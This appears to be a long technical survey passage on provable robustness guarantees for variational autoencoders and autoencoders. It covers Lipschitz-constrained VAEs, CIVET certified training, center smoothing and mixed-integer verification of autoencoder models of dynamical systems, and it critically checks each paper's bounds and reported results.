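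## Training variational autoencoders that carry a guarantee

Proving something about a network is easier if its designers planned for the proof. Böing's affine-piece penalty made ordinary autoencoders easier to verify by leaving the solver fewer cases to check. A guarantee for a VAE also has to cover the random draw of the code, and the box in Dathathri and colleagues' decoder proof left out most draws. Barrett and colleagues limit how far the encoder and decoder can stretch distances, so the guarantee follows from constants that the designer chooses before training. In *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) instead train the network to reduce an upper bound on its worst error, without imposing such limits.

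### One margin for every input

Barrett and colleagues call their models Lipschitz-VAEs. They require that when an input x changes by d, the reconstruction moves by at most r with a probability above ε:

P(‖g(z′) − g(z)‖ ≤ r) > ε.

Here g is the decoder, z is a random code for x, z′ is an independent random code for x + d, and all distances are L2. In this formula, ε is a probability, not the size of a box. Both reconstructions are random, so a very noisy VAE can fail the test even when d is zero.

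The margin is the largest radius within which this holds for every d. Camuto and colleagues could only estimate it after training, and their formula assumed that a perturbation does not change the code's standard deviations. Barrett and colleagues make that assumption true by fixing the standard deviations σ at the same values for every input. The margin then depends on the decoder's Lipschitz constant a, the Lipschitz constant b of the encoder's centre μ, and the length s of the vector σ.

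The proof works backwards from the output. The decoder stretches distances by at most a, so the reconstruction moves by at most r whenever z and z′ are within r/a of each other. The perturbation shifts the centre of the codes by at most b‖d‖, and the two random draws add 2s² to the average squared distance between the codes. Barrett and colleagues use 4s² instead, which is looser but still valid. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches t with a probability of at most its average divided by t. Therefore

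P(‖z′ − z‖ ≥ r/a) ≤ (b²‖d‖² + 4s²) / (r/a)².

The requirement holds as long as the right-hand side is below 1 − ε. Solving for ‖d‖ gives

margin ≥ √((1 − ε)(r/a)² − 4s²) / b.

This applies to every possible input, including inputs unlike the training data.

In one experiment, Barrett and colleagues set r to 8, ε to 0.5 and s to 0.1. The formula then gives a margin of about 0.22 when a = b = 5, and about 0.05 when a = b = 10. An MNIST image has a length of at most 28, the square root of its number of pixels. A perturbation of length 0.22, spread evenly over the pixels, changes each one by 0.008, or 2 brightness levels out of 255, and a perturbation of length 0.05 changes each by about half a level. Barrett and colleagues illustrate their method with attacks of length up to 3, more than 13 times the larger margin.

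An r of 8 is also generous. About half of MNIST digits have a digit of another class within a distance of 6.4 (the square root of Dathathri and colleagues' threshold), so a reconstruction could change from one digit into another and still count as stable. With r = 4, the margin for a = b = 5 falls to 0.11.

With ε = 0.5, nearly half of all pairs of draws may differ by more than r. If the user asks for 99%, Markov's inequality gives no margin in this example, because (1 − ε)(r/a)² is smaller than 4s². Barrett and colleagues also derive a second bound from the chi-squared distribution, whose tail falls much faster, and use whichever is larger. For a code of 10 numbers, the second bound gives a margin of 0.13 at 99% and 0.18 at 50%.

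If the decoder always uses the centre of the distribution instead of a random sample, the guarantee holds with certainty. A perturbation d then moves the reconstruction by at most ab‖d‖, so with a = b = 5, any perturbation of length up to 0.32 moves it by at most 8.

The standard deviations can also vary with the input, provided that σ has a known Lipschitz constant c. The margin at x is then at least the positive D that solves

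b²D² + (cD + 2s)² = (1 − ε)(r/a)²,

where s is now the length of σ(x). In the paper's solution of this equation (its Lemma 2), the term 4s² appears as 4s, although the derivation has the square. With a = b = c = 5 and the other values as before, the correct margin is 0.14 and the printed formula gives 0.11. The misprint is harmless here, but it would overstate the margin if s were above 1.

### Layers that cannot stretch distances

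The layers' stretch factors multiply, so in a three-layer network with a Lipschitz constant of 5, each layer may stretch distances by up to the cube root of 5, about 1.71. Barrett and colleagues first make sure that no layer stretches distances, then multiply each layer's weighted sums by 1.71.

To do this, they make each weight matrix W orthonormal, which means that all its stretch factors (its singular values) equal 1. The method, Björck orthonormalization, repeats the step

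W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)),

which turns a stretch factor v into v(3 − v²)/2. A factor of 0.8 becomes 0.944, then 0.995, then 0.99997. Barrett and colleagues use 3 repetitions for most of training and 50 at the end. If v is between 0 and 2, the result is never larger than 1 in size, so stopping early leaves some directions slightly shrunken but does not break the guarantee. Gradient descent can pass through these steps, so the VAE trains much like any other.

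The activation function must not stretch distances either. ReLU meets this condition, but combining it with such weights severely limits what the network can compute. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that these networks cannot represent the absolute value |x|. The slope of |x| is 1 or −1 almost everywhere, so every layer would have to pass on changes in x without shrinking them, but an inactive ReLU neuron blocks them.

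Their alternative, GroupSort, divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. To compute |x|, the first layer can output x/√2 and −x/√2. Sorting puts the larger value last. The next layer then subtracts the smaller value from the larger and divides by √2, which gives |x|. With ReLU instead of sorting, adding the two outputs and dividing by √2 gives only |x|/2.

### How the margins compare with attacks

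Barrett and colleagues trained their networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Each encoder and decoder had three fully connected layers, and the code consisted of 10 numbers. They then estimated the margins with the maximum-damage attack. Every estimate was above the proved bound, as the theorem requires.

The bounds were often loose. A Lipschitz constant has to hold over the whole input space, but a network may stretch distances much less near any particular image. In the proof, Barrett and colleagues also use a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the decoder's last step, a sigmoid function that keeps pixels between 0 and 1, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼. Using ¼ would divide a by four and raise the margin in the example from 0.22 to 0.90 without changing the network.

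Lipschitz-VAEs had larger estimated margins on average than a standard VAE at every Lipschitz constant tested. Smaller constants gave larger margins but worse reconstructions. Barrett and colleagues put the useful range at about 5 to 10, because reconstructions are too poor below 5 and the model is about as easy to attack as a standard VAE above 10.

The constraint also makes the trained encoders spread their codes much more widely than a standard VAE does. If the decoder can stretch distances by at most a factor of 5, two digits that are 6.4 apart need codes at least 1.28 apart to be reconstructed accurately. The wider spread is a problem for generating new images, because the usual method draws codes from a bell curve around zero, where few training codes lie. Barrett and colleagues reduced the spread by giving more weight to the training term that keeps codes close to that bell curve.

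### Reducing a random network to a deterministic one

CIVET (Certified Interval Variational Autoencoder Training), a method by Xu and colleagues, applies certified training to VAEs. Researchers had developed certified training mainly for classifiers. It reduces an upper bound on the loss over a whole box around each training input, whereas adversarial training reduces the loss only at the bad inputs an attack finds.

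For a VAE, the bound has to make an exception for unlikely draws, because a bell curve gives some probability to codes arbitrarily far from its mean. Xu and colleagues therefore let the user choose a small probability δ and an error function M, such as the mean squared difference between the output and the original image. They define the worst-case error as the smallest t such that, for every input in the box, the output's error is at most t with probability at least 1 − δ.

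They bound it with a support set, a set S of codes that contains at least 1 − δ of the probability for every input in the box. Let t be the largest error that the decoder makes on any code in S. For any input in the box,

P(error ≤ t) ≥ P(code in S) ≥ 1 − δ.

The first step holds because every code in S has an error of at most t, and the second holds by the definition of S. So the worst-case error is at most t. Only the choice of S is now random, and the remaining task is to bound an ordinary decoder over a fixed region.

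A bad choice of S makes the bound useless. For example, the set of all codes is always a support set, but the decoder's error over it may be enormous. Xu and colleagues use boxes because interval bound propagation can quickly bound the decoder's output over a box. They apply the same method to the encoder to get a range for the centre μ and the standard deviation σ of each number in the code.

In their example, a single code number has a centre between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation between 1 and 2, and δ is 0.05. The hardest distributions to contain have a standard deviation of 2 and a centre of either 0 or 1. An interval from −3.54 to 4.54 is just wide enough to contain 95% of draws from either one. If the centre is 1, about 3.8% of draws land above the interval and 1.2% below it.

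Suppose the decoder computes max(0, z)/10 and the correct output is 0.1. Over that interval, the output ranges from 0 to 0.454, so the error is at most 0.354. The true worst-case error is about 0.329. The bound is slightly too high because it doesn't count draws below −3.54, which lie outside the interval but have an error of only 0.1.

With more numbers in the code, each interval must hold a larger share of the probability. Because the draws are independent for any given input, each interval in a code of d numbers must hold a probability of (1 − δ)^(1/d). For 32 numbers and δ = 0.05, this is 99.84%, and each interval has to extend about 3.2 standard deviations beyond the range of the centre (slightly less if that range is wide). That is more than six times the distance at which Dathathri and colleagues could still verify half of their digits, using a decoder that was not trained for verification.

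### Training on three boxes at once

For each training image, CIVET first computes the ranges of μ and σ. It then builds support boxes for δ = 0.35, 0.2 and 0.05, pushes each one through the decoder and computes an upper bound on the error over it. The training loss is

0.65 · L(0.35) + 0.15 · L(0.2) + 0.15 · L(0.05),

where L(δ) is the bound for that box. The smallest box has a weight equal to the probability it covers, and each larger box has a weight equal to the probability it adds. A large box covers little extra probability but has much looser bounds, so giving it more weight would mostly penalise the looseness. The ends of the boxes depend on the encoder's weights, so one gradient step improves the encoder and decoder together.

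Training on large input boxes from the start tends to fail, so CIVET first trains on the ordinary VAE loss for 250 batches, then adds its own loss and widens the input box from zero to full size over the next 250. After that, it trains on the sum of both losses with the box at full size.

Xu and colleagues also trained with the largest box alone. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, this raised the certified mean squared error from 0.0153 to 0.0219 and the ordinary error from 0.0062 to 0.0075. Including the smaller boxes in training therefore improved even the guarantee for the largest one.

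### Predicting a radio channel

The first tests used FIRE, a VAE for mobile networks. A base station with several antennas needs information about the channel to each phone, meaning how its signal changes on the way there. Normally the phone measures the channel and sends the result back, which uses spectrum. FIRE instead predicts the channel from the signal that the phone sends to the base station. The error function compares FIRE's output with the measured channel, because the output is not meant to match the input.

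The data are 10,000 measurements from an antenna moving around a 10 by 7 metre space with metal cupboards and other obstacles. Xu and colleagues trained on 80% of them. They report the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, where higher is better. A model that always predicted zero would score 0 dB, because its error would be as strong as the channel itself.

The table shows the results for perturbations of up to 25% of the average amplitude.

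| Training | Ordinary SNR | Certified SNR | SNR under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.79 dB | −2.35 dB | 10.16 dB |
| PGD | 17.40 dB | 3.17 dB | 14.09 dB |
| CIVET | 15.82 dB | 13.88 dB | 15.43 dB |

The certificate for the standard network is worse than the score for predicting zero, so it provides no useful guarantee. CIVET's certificate of 13.88 dB corresponds to an error of about 4% of the channel's power. On unaltered signals, CIVET is about 2 dB less accurate than the standard network, with an error of 2.6% of the channel's power compared with 1.7%.

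The column for the attack, RAFA, is less dependable. The standard network scored 5.35 dB under attack at a budget of 15% but 14.32 dB at 20%. Every perturbation within the smaller budget is also within the larger one, so the attack at 20% must have missed perturbations much more damaging than those it found.

Xu and colleagues compute the certified figures with a verifier based on *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021). That paper extends the multipliers of the semidefinite method to stochastic networks by replacing each number with a function of a layer's values. Any choice of functions gives a valid upper bound, as long as the last step evaluates or bounds the result correctly.

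### Reconstructing images

For images, Xu and colleagues used VAEs whose encoder and decoder each had three convolutional layers and one linear layer. The codes had 32 numbers for MNIST and 64 for CIFAR-10. The table gives mean squared errors averaged over 10,000 test images, and the certificates use δ = 0.05. The last column gives the error under the more damaging of two attacks, a latent attack and the maximum-damage attack.

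| Data and largest change per pixel | Training | Ordinary | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.1426 | 0.0873 |
| | PGD | 0.0025 | 0.0648 | 0.0102 |
| | CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0089 | 0.0078 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.1884 | 0.0922 |
| | PGD | 0.0027 | 0.0972 | 0.0386 |
| | CIVET | 0.0031 | 0.0274 | 0.0261 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 0.0041 | 0.0340 | 0.0216 |
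| | PGD | 0.0041 | 0.0167 | 0.0068 |
| | CIVET | 0.0049 | 0.0055 | 0.0054 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 0.0041 | 0.2098 | 0.0801 |
| | PGD | 0.0043 | 0.0760 | 0.0173 |
| | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0153 | 0.0124 |

An autoencoder that returned the average MNIST digit for every input would have a mean squared error of about 0.067. The standard network's certified error bounds on MNIST are higher than that, and the PGD network's bound at 0.1 is barely lower. CIVET's bound at 0.1 is 0.0089. Changing every pixel of an image by 0.1 produces a mean squared error of 0.01, so on average CIVET's output is provably closer to the original than the most heavily altered input is.

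The certified error bounds for the CIVET networks are only 2 to 23% above the errors that the attacks reached, so they are close to the true worst-case errors. For the PGD networks, the bounds are 2.5 to 6 times the errors under attack, a gap too wide to show how robust these networks are.

CIVET increased the ordinary error by 17 to 51% compared with standard training, with the largest increase on CIFAR-10 with the larger changes. Training on CIFAR-10 took 296 minutes instead of 45, mainly because CIVET passes three boxes through the decoder.

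All these figures are averages over test images, so a few images may have much weaker certificates. The paper doesn't report the worst one.

### CIVET against Lipschitz-VAEs

Xu and colleagues compared CIVET with the Lipschitz-VAE on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. On CIFAR-10, CIVET's ordinary errors were 41 to 45% lower and its certified errors were 43 to 48% lower. On MNIST, with small fully connected networks like those of Barrett and colleagues, the certified errors were close. CIVET had the lower certified error for changes of 0.1 (0.0230 against 0.0253), and the Lipschitz-VAE had the lower one for changes of 0.3 (0.0486 against 0.0507). CIVET reconstructed unaltered digits better in both cases.

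The comparison suits CIVET because it measures squared error over boxes, which CIVET trains for, while Lipschitz-VAEs aim at stability within an L2 ball. A box that extends 0.1 to each side of an MNIST image contains perturbations of L2 length up to 2.8, about 12 times the margin of 0.22 in the earlier example. Barrett and colleagues had also tested only fully connected networks, so Xu and colleagues had to adapt the method to CIFAR-10. *CTBENCH* (2024), which compares certified training methods for networks without randomness, gives another reason for caution, because it found that the reported advantages of recent methods shrink considerably when older methods are tuned as carefully.

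CIVET can probably be improved. Xu and colleagues tried a variant that first runs an attack, then trains only on a box one tenth as wide around the input the attack finds. The training loss is no longer an upper bound over the full region, but the certificate remains valid because the verifier still checks all of it. On CIFAR-10 with changes of 8/255, the ordinary error fell from 0.0062 to 0.0054 and the certified error from 0.0153 to 0.0151. Tighter relaxations may also help. Balauca (2025), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, reports that training with them beats earlier methods in many settings if the training loss is smoothed first.

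### Choosing between the two guarantees

A Lipschitz-VAE certifies stability but not accuracy. Its margin holds for every input and comes from constants in the design, so a user doesn't have to run a verifier on each new image. However, making a and b smaller to increase the margin pushes the VAE towards the useless constant autoencoder.

CIVET bounds whatever error function the user chooses, so its guarantee can be about accuracy. The error function needs a correct answer to compare with, such as the original image or the measured channel. Each input needs its own certificate, which covers only the box around that input. In use, the operator may have only the altered input and not know which box it came from.

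Both guarantees hold only with a stated probability over the VAE's sampling. With δ = 0.05, up to 5 reconstructions in 100 may exceed the certified error, and the certificate does not limit how large the error is in those cases. The guarantees also assume that the attacker chooses the perturbation before the VAE draws its code. If the software uses a predictable random seed, an attacker could look for a perturbation that is harmful for that particular draw.

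Neither guarantee covers systems that use the code for something other than reconstruction. *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree* (2026) proves that even a VAE with perfect reconstructions may write one code and read another. Codes need separate certification methods. The certificate in *RST* (2026), for example, concerns the information in the code and does not involve the decoder.

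## Certifying a smoothed autoencoder by sampling noise

The proofs in the previous sections use a network's weights, and they become slow or loose as the network grows. Randomised smoothing only requires running the network. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues used it in 2019 to certify large image classifiers. Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies every copy and returns the most common answer. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) adapts the idea to outputs such as images.

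### The centre of half the outputs

Noisy copies of an image give slightly different reconstructions, so there is no most common one to return. The average is a poor substitute because a few extreme outputs can shift it a lot. For networks that output a single number, *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the median, which a few extreme values can't move far.

Center smoothing similarly adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image x, runs the autoencoder on the noisy copies, and looks for the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. The centre of that ball, f̄(x), is the smoothed reconstruction. The user can choose how to measure distance between outputs, but changes to the input are measured in L2.

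### Why the centre cannot move far

Take any set of inputs that has probability p when the noise is centred on x. If the centre moves by a distance d, the set still has a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The set that loses the most probability is everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to the move. That boundary starts Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations ahead of the centre, and the move brings it d/σ closer.

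For d = σ, a set with a probability of 84.1% keeps a probability of at least 50%, because Φ⁻¹(0.841) is 1 and Φ(0) is 0.5. So if a ball of radius R around f̄(x) holds slightly more than 84.1% of the outputs at x, it still holds more than half of the outputs at any x′ within σ of x.

The smallest ball that holds at least half of the noisy reconstructions of x′ is centred on f̄(x′). The ball of radius R around f̄(x) holds more than half of them, so the two balls must overlap, and the first has a radius of at most R. Therefore f̄(x′) is at most 2R from f̄(x).

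This argument works for any network, but the bound can be much larger than the actual change. If the input is a single number and the network copies it, changing the input by σ moves the centre by exactly σ. An interval that holds 84.1% of the outputs extends 1.41σ to each side of the centre, so the bound is 2.82σ.

The bound gets looser as the autoencoder keeps more dimensions. Suppose an autoencoder projects each image onto 256 fixed directions. Changing the image by 2σ moves the reconstruction by at most 2σ, but noise scatters the outputs about √256σ = 16σ from their centre. The bound is therefore about 35σ. An early version of *Center Smoothing* notes that this scatter depends on how many directions the network keeps, not on the number of pixels, so autoencoders with short codes should get tighter certificates.

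### A million noisy copies

Kumar and Goldstein estimate the centre by taking the outputs for 10,000 noisy copies and choosing the one with the smallest median distance to the others. The smallest ball around this output that holds half the sample may have up to twice the radius of the smallest such ball centred anywhere, which raises the bound from 2R to 3R. They then use 10,000 fresh copies to check that the ball holds about half of the outputs. If the check fails, the procedure returns no answer.

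To find R, they run another million noisy copies of x through the autoencoder and sort the outputs by distance from the centre. As a safety margin, they require the ball to keep 55% of the outputs after x changes, rather than 50%. To meet this requirement, the ball must hold 87.0% of the outputs at x for a change of size σ, or 98.3% for a change of size 2σ. They add 0.16 percentage points to that share for sampling error and set R to the distance that covers the resulting share of the million outputs.

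The certificate holds with 99% confidence. The remaining 1% is split equally between the risk that R is too small and the risk that the smoothed autoencoder chooses its centre badly at the altered input. The second risk recurs on every run, so an attacker who submits 1,000 altered images could get about five reconstructions that break the bound.

The sampling allowance also limits how large a change the method can certify. At about 2.8σ, the required share reaches 100% and the procedure fails. Certifying 4σ with the published formula would take nearly 8 billion samples. A sharper formula, based on the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, would need only about 290,000 if R is the largest distance among them.

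### Why these samples give an upper bound

Random tests that find no failures show only that bad inputs are rare, and the errors on those inputs could still be large. Smoothing makes the noise part of the model, so the reconstruction at x′ depends on where most noisy copies of x′ are reconstructed, and a rare bad copy cannot move it far. The shift bound then uses the shares measured around x to bound the shares around every nearby x′, so an estimated probability gives a bound on the worst case.

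The method works with any network architecture and requires no access to the weights. The samples come from the network as it actually runs, so rounding inside the network does not undermine the certificate the way it can undermine one proved for exact arithmetic.

### Tests on digits and photographs

Kumar and Goldstein tested convolutional autoencoders with codes of 256 numbers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained the networks on noisy images, with σ from 0.1 to 0.5, and smoothed each one with noise of the same σ. They certified the smoothed networks for input changes with L2 lengths from 0.2 to 1.0. On an MNIST image, a change of length 1 spread evenly over the pixels changes each by about 9 brightness levels out of 255. The noise is far larger, with a length of about 14 at σ = 0.5. For comparison, two randomly chosen digits are typically about 10 apart.

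The certificate uses total variation distance to measure changes in the output. This distance is calculated by subtracting one image from the other and adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the result. It is zero if every pixel becomes brighter by the same amount, so the certificate does not rule out such a change.

Kumar and Goldstein report medians over 50 test images for each setting. The certified output change grew with the input change, and the smoothed reconstruction differed from the original network's by much less than the certified change. For scale, they give the largest possible distances as 1,458 for MNIST and 5,766 for CIFAR-10. The true maxima are twice as high, because neighbouring pixels in a difference image can differ by up to 2, not 1.

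The tests with L2 distance are easier to judge. For input changes of 2σ, the certified output changes stayed below 19.04 on MNIST and 37.69 on CIFAR-10. But averaging the noisy outputs of any network with pixel values between 0 and 1 guarantees these limits, so a certificate is informative only if it is well below them. Typical digits are about 10 apart, so a bound just under 19 would allow one digit to turn into another. Networks trained without noise had worse certificates, and their outputs changed more when smoothed.

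Center smoothing can also produce bounds too loose to guarantee anything. *Certified L2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) applies it to maps of which pixels influence a digit classifier. The bounds on the distance ranged from 1.207 to 1.998, but that distance can never exceed 1.

Kumar and Goldstein observed similar trends in another experiment, in which networks rebuilt images from 256 random measurements that the attacker could alter. Medical scanners also reconstruct images from measurements, but *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)* (2023) reports that smoothing a whole MRI model is ineffective. SMUG instead builds smoothing into the separate steps of the reconstruction.

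The largest model in *Center Smoothing* is BigGAN, a generator that works like a decoder and turns 128 numbers into a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. For large images, the method compares only about 30 candidate centres, which saves memory. Kumar and Goldstein measured the output with the perceptual distance LPIPS. LPIPS satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a factor of 2, so the bound rises to 10R. They certified changes to the code of length 0.01 to 0.05, which is tiny for a random code with a typical length of about 11. (The paper gives the safety margin in this test as 0.8, but it cannot exceed 0.5, so 0.08 is more likely.)

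Smoothing and certifying one image took one to three minutes on a single graphics card. Even without a certificate, each smoothed reconstruction takes 20,000 runs of the autoencoder. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) says that smoothing's main weakness is the time it takes.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed autoencoder, not to the original network. The circle autoencoder described earlier reconstructs a thousandth of the circumference badly. With σ = 0.1, only about 2.5% of the noisy copies of a point on that arc land among the badly reconstructed inputs, so the smoothed reconstruction is close to the point. The original network can still have an error of nearly 2 on that arc.

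A smoothed autoencoder can still be used for compression. The estimated centre is the network's output for one of the noisy copies, so after the 20,000 runs that encoding takes, the user can store that copy's code and decode it later in a single run.

The guarantee also covers only stability, so the constant autoencoder gets a perfect certificate, with R = 0, however far its output is from the input. The triangle inequality can turn a certificate into an error bound, as in the first section, here using 3R as the limit on how far the reconstruction moves.

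### Newer certificates

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) still cites Kumar and Goldstein for smoothing models with outputs in general metric spaces. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) suggests combining center smoothing with another kind of smoothing to certify image reconstruction against changes confined to one patch. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) averages an encoder's codes over noise and certifies a minimum similarity in direction between the codes of a clean image and its attacked version.

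*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for networks whose outputs fall into separate groups, and names VAEs as one kind of model it covers. Suppose a VAE reconstructs 60% of the noisy copies of an unclear digit as a 4 and 40% as a 9. A ball that holds 84% of the outputs must include some of both, so the certificate is too wide to be useful. The method instead smooths each group separately, then picks one of the results at random according to its group's share of the outputs. It guarantees a minimum probability that the result lies in one of several small regions. The method was tested on traffic prediction and on flying a simulated quadrotor, where it cut collisions by 90% relative to the best earlier smoothing method. It was not tested on images.

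For networks that output a single number, Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, get tighter bounds by measuring how much the outputs vary. If C is the variance of the outputs under the noise, a change of length d moves their average by at most

√C · √(exp(d²/σ²) − 1).

For the network that copies its input, an input change of σ gives a bound of 1.31σ, compared with 2.82σ from center smoothing. Also using the slope of the smoothed function reduces the bound to exactly σ. Zhang and Frank tested the method on predicting the rotation angle of a digit, but the variance formula could also be applied to images, one direction at a time. If the variances were known, it would give a bound of about 7.3σ instead of 35σ for the projection onto 256 directions and an input change of 2σ.

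Smoothing can also certify the reconstruction error. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) smooths an anomaly detector's score by taking its median over noisy copies of the input. The shift bound implies that the median at any x′ within σ of x is at most the 84th percentile at x. If the score is the reconstruction error and at least 85% of the noisy copies of x have errors below 0.1, the median error at any such x′ is also below 0.1. This is less useful for a denoiser, whose error includes the noise it removed.

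The certificate also allows for shifts in time, unlike the box around the 30-step sine wave in the first section. It uses dynamic time warping, a distance that lines up two signals before comparing them. With 1,000 samples and σ = 0.5, the share of test windows with any certificate ranged from 11% to nearly 100%, depending on the detector and the data. Steep signals are difficult to certify. For the sine wave, the method would first need an L2 certificate of about 3.8, but with these settings it can certify at most about 1.2.

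Designers who control the architecture can avoid sampling. In *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration*, Shukla and Nair (2026) build image denoisers with a Lipschitz constant below 1. The stability guarantee holds with certainty and takes one run per image. They report that their denoisers come closer than earlier designs of this kind to the quality of unconstrained ones. Center smoothing remains an option for certifying a network that someone else has already trained.

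## Checking an autoencoder that predicts a physical system

An autoencoder can also predict what a physical system will do next. Its encoder compresses a record of the system's recent inputs and outputs, and its decoder turns the code into a prediction of the next output. The user checks this prediction against the system's actual next output instead of the autoencoder's own input. If the user has equations for the system, a solver can use them to search all possible records for the one on which the prediction is furthest off. *Certification of Autoencoder-based Models for Dynamical Systems* (Ledda, Deplano and colleagues, 2025) does this for three small systems. The work is motivated by controllers that use such models to predict the effects of their actions, because a wrong prediction can lead to an unsafe action.

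### One problem for the system and the network

Let u_k be the input at step k (such as the power of a pump), x_k the system's state and y_k its measured output. The equations give the next state from the current state and input, and the output from the state. The autoencoder receives 100 steps of inputs and outputs and predicts the next output, ŷ_100. The search is

maximise (ŷ_100 − y_100)² over all allowed inputs u_0, …, u_99, starting from x_0 = 0.

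The solver chooses only the inputs, and the equations determine everything else. The modelled system could therefore produce every record the solver considers, unlike many of the curves in the boxes around sine waves and heartbeats.

Ledda and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU neuron with weighted sum s and output h, they use a binary variable b, which is 0 or 1, and a large constant M:

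h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ M·b, h ≤ s + M·(1 − b).

If b is 1, the second and fourth constraints force h to equal s. If b is 0, the first and third force h to be 0. This replaces the "or" in Böing's logical formula.

The system's equations are also encoded with binary variables. A piecewise-linear system follows a different linear rule in each part of its state space. Each step has one binary variable per part, and exactly one of them must be 1, which selects the rule for that step. Modeling a car with three gears over 100 steps takes 300 of these variables, while the network takes only 36.

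The objective is quadratic because it squares the difference between two variables, the prediction and the true output. All three test systems have a single output, so the square isn't essential. A solver could maximise the linear expressions ŷ − y and y − ŷ separately and take the larger result.

### Three systems and their worst errors

The encoder and the decoder each have three layers of six ReLU neurons. Ledda and colleagues trained them on 20,000 samples and kept 2,000 for validation. They generated the data by driving each system with step signals whose heights came from a standard normal distribution and adding a little noise.

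The first system is an abstract linear one. The second models the speed of a car that changes gear automatically. In the third, a pump fills an upper tank that drains into a lower one, and the output is the lower tank's water level.

| System | Inputs tested | States tested | Worst squared error found | Plain error | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 to 2 | −15 to 15 | 56.40 | 7.5 | 0.26 s |
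| Gears | −4 to 4 | 0 to 10 | 58.98 | 7.7 | 0.90 s |
| Two tanks | −4 to 4 | 0 to 10 | 31.92 | 5.6 | 4.14 s |

Ledda and colleagues do not report the average validation error, so we cannot tell how much worse the worst case is than a typical one. They also normalised the signals for training but do not say whether the errors are in normalised or original units. If they are in the original units, a comparison with some simple predictors shows that the errors are very large.

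For the linear system, the equations keep the output between about −15 and 15. Predicting that the next output will equal the last one would never be wrong by more than 3.0, well under half the autoencoder's 7.5. There is even an exact formula:

y_k = 1.9·y_(k−1) − 0.9125·y_(k−2) + u_(k−1) − u_(k−2).

It uses four of the 200 numbers that the autoencoder receives. The error of 7.5 is therefore a failure of this particular network, unlike the minimum error that a short code imposes on reconstruction.

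For the car, always guessing a speed of 5 would never be wrong by more than 5 within the tested range. For the tanks, the levels settle at 10.24 and 4.55 with the pump at its maximum. If the tanks start empty, the lower one never rises above 4.55, so the prediction is off by more than the whole range of possible levels. That level changes by at most 0.64 per step, so predicting no change would give a worst error almost nine times smaller.

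For a user who can't tolerate errors of that size, one such history is enough to reject the autoencoder.

### Is it a certificate?

Ledda and colleagues conclude that their method formally bounds the error. The best history found gives only a lower bound on the worst error, but branch and bound also computes the upper bound that a certificate needs, using a relaxation of the problem. Gurobi, the solver they used, stops by default when the two bounds differ by less than 0.01% of the best value found, according to its *MIPGap* page. For the linear system, that would put the worst squared error between 56.40 and 56.41.

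However, the paper gives only the best values and solving times, not the upper bounds or the solver's final status. For the first two systems, the solver probably closed the gap between the best value and the upper bound, since it finished in under a second and the paper mentions no time limit. For the tanks, Ledda and colleagues say they have only a lower bound, because the problem is nonconvex.

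The tank equations contain square roots, so they are not piecewise linear and fall outside the method's stated assumptions. The paper does not explain how the program represents them. Each square root √x can be represented exactly by a variable r ≥ 0 with r² = x. According to Gurobi's *Question on global optimality certification for nonconvex MIQCP (bilinear terms + binaries)*, the solver searches the whole space for models with such constraints and keeps a valid bound on the optimum. A proved upper bound for the tanks may therefore have been possible, but 100 steps with two tanks involve about 200 square roots, so solving could take far longer than four seconds.

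Even after the solver closes the gap, its result can be wrong if the constant M is too small. Suppose M is 10 and some history gives a neuron a weighted sum of 12. The constraints then require h to be at least 12 and at most 10, so the solver excludes that history as infeasible. If that history was the worst one, the reported maximum is too low, and the output contains no sign of the error.

Ledda and colleagues suggest computing M and similar constants from the ranges in the training data. This is risky because the solver searches for unusual histories, which may go beyond those ranges. Their formula for M also uses the largest value of a weighted sum when it should use the largest absolute value. If the sum ranges from −12 to 5, the formula gives an M of 5, but M must be at least 12 for the constraints to be valid. Interval bound propagation would give safe constants with little computation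 if it starts from the full range of inputs and outputs that the check allows. A larger M usually only makes the relaxation looser and the solver slower.

The inputs can also take a state outside its tested range. In the linear system, a constant input of 2 is allowed, but it takes the second state to about 20, while the tested range is −15 to 15. If the program enforced that range, it left out this history. In the gear model, braking from a standstill makes the speed negative, which is also outside the range.

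### Which histories the check covers

The tested inputs differ from those in training. For the linear system, the check covers inputs from 0 to 2, but about 52% of the step heights drawn for training would fall outside that range, almost all because they are negative. For the other two systems, the check covers inputs from −4 to 4, but about 95% of the training heights would lie between −2 and 2, so few training examples would be near the limits. The solver can also change the input at every step, which produces records very unlike the training signals.

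Some of the large errors may come from such records. These errors matter if a controller could produce the records. If it could not, the user can add linear constraints to exclude them, such as a limit on how fast the input may change.

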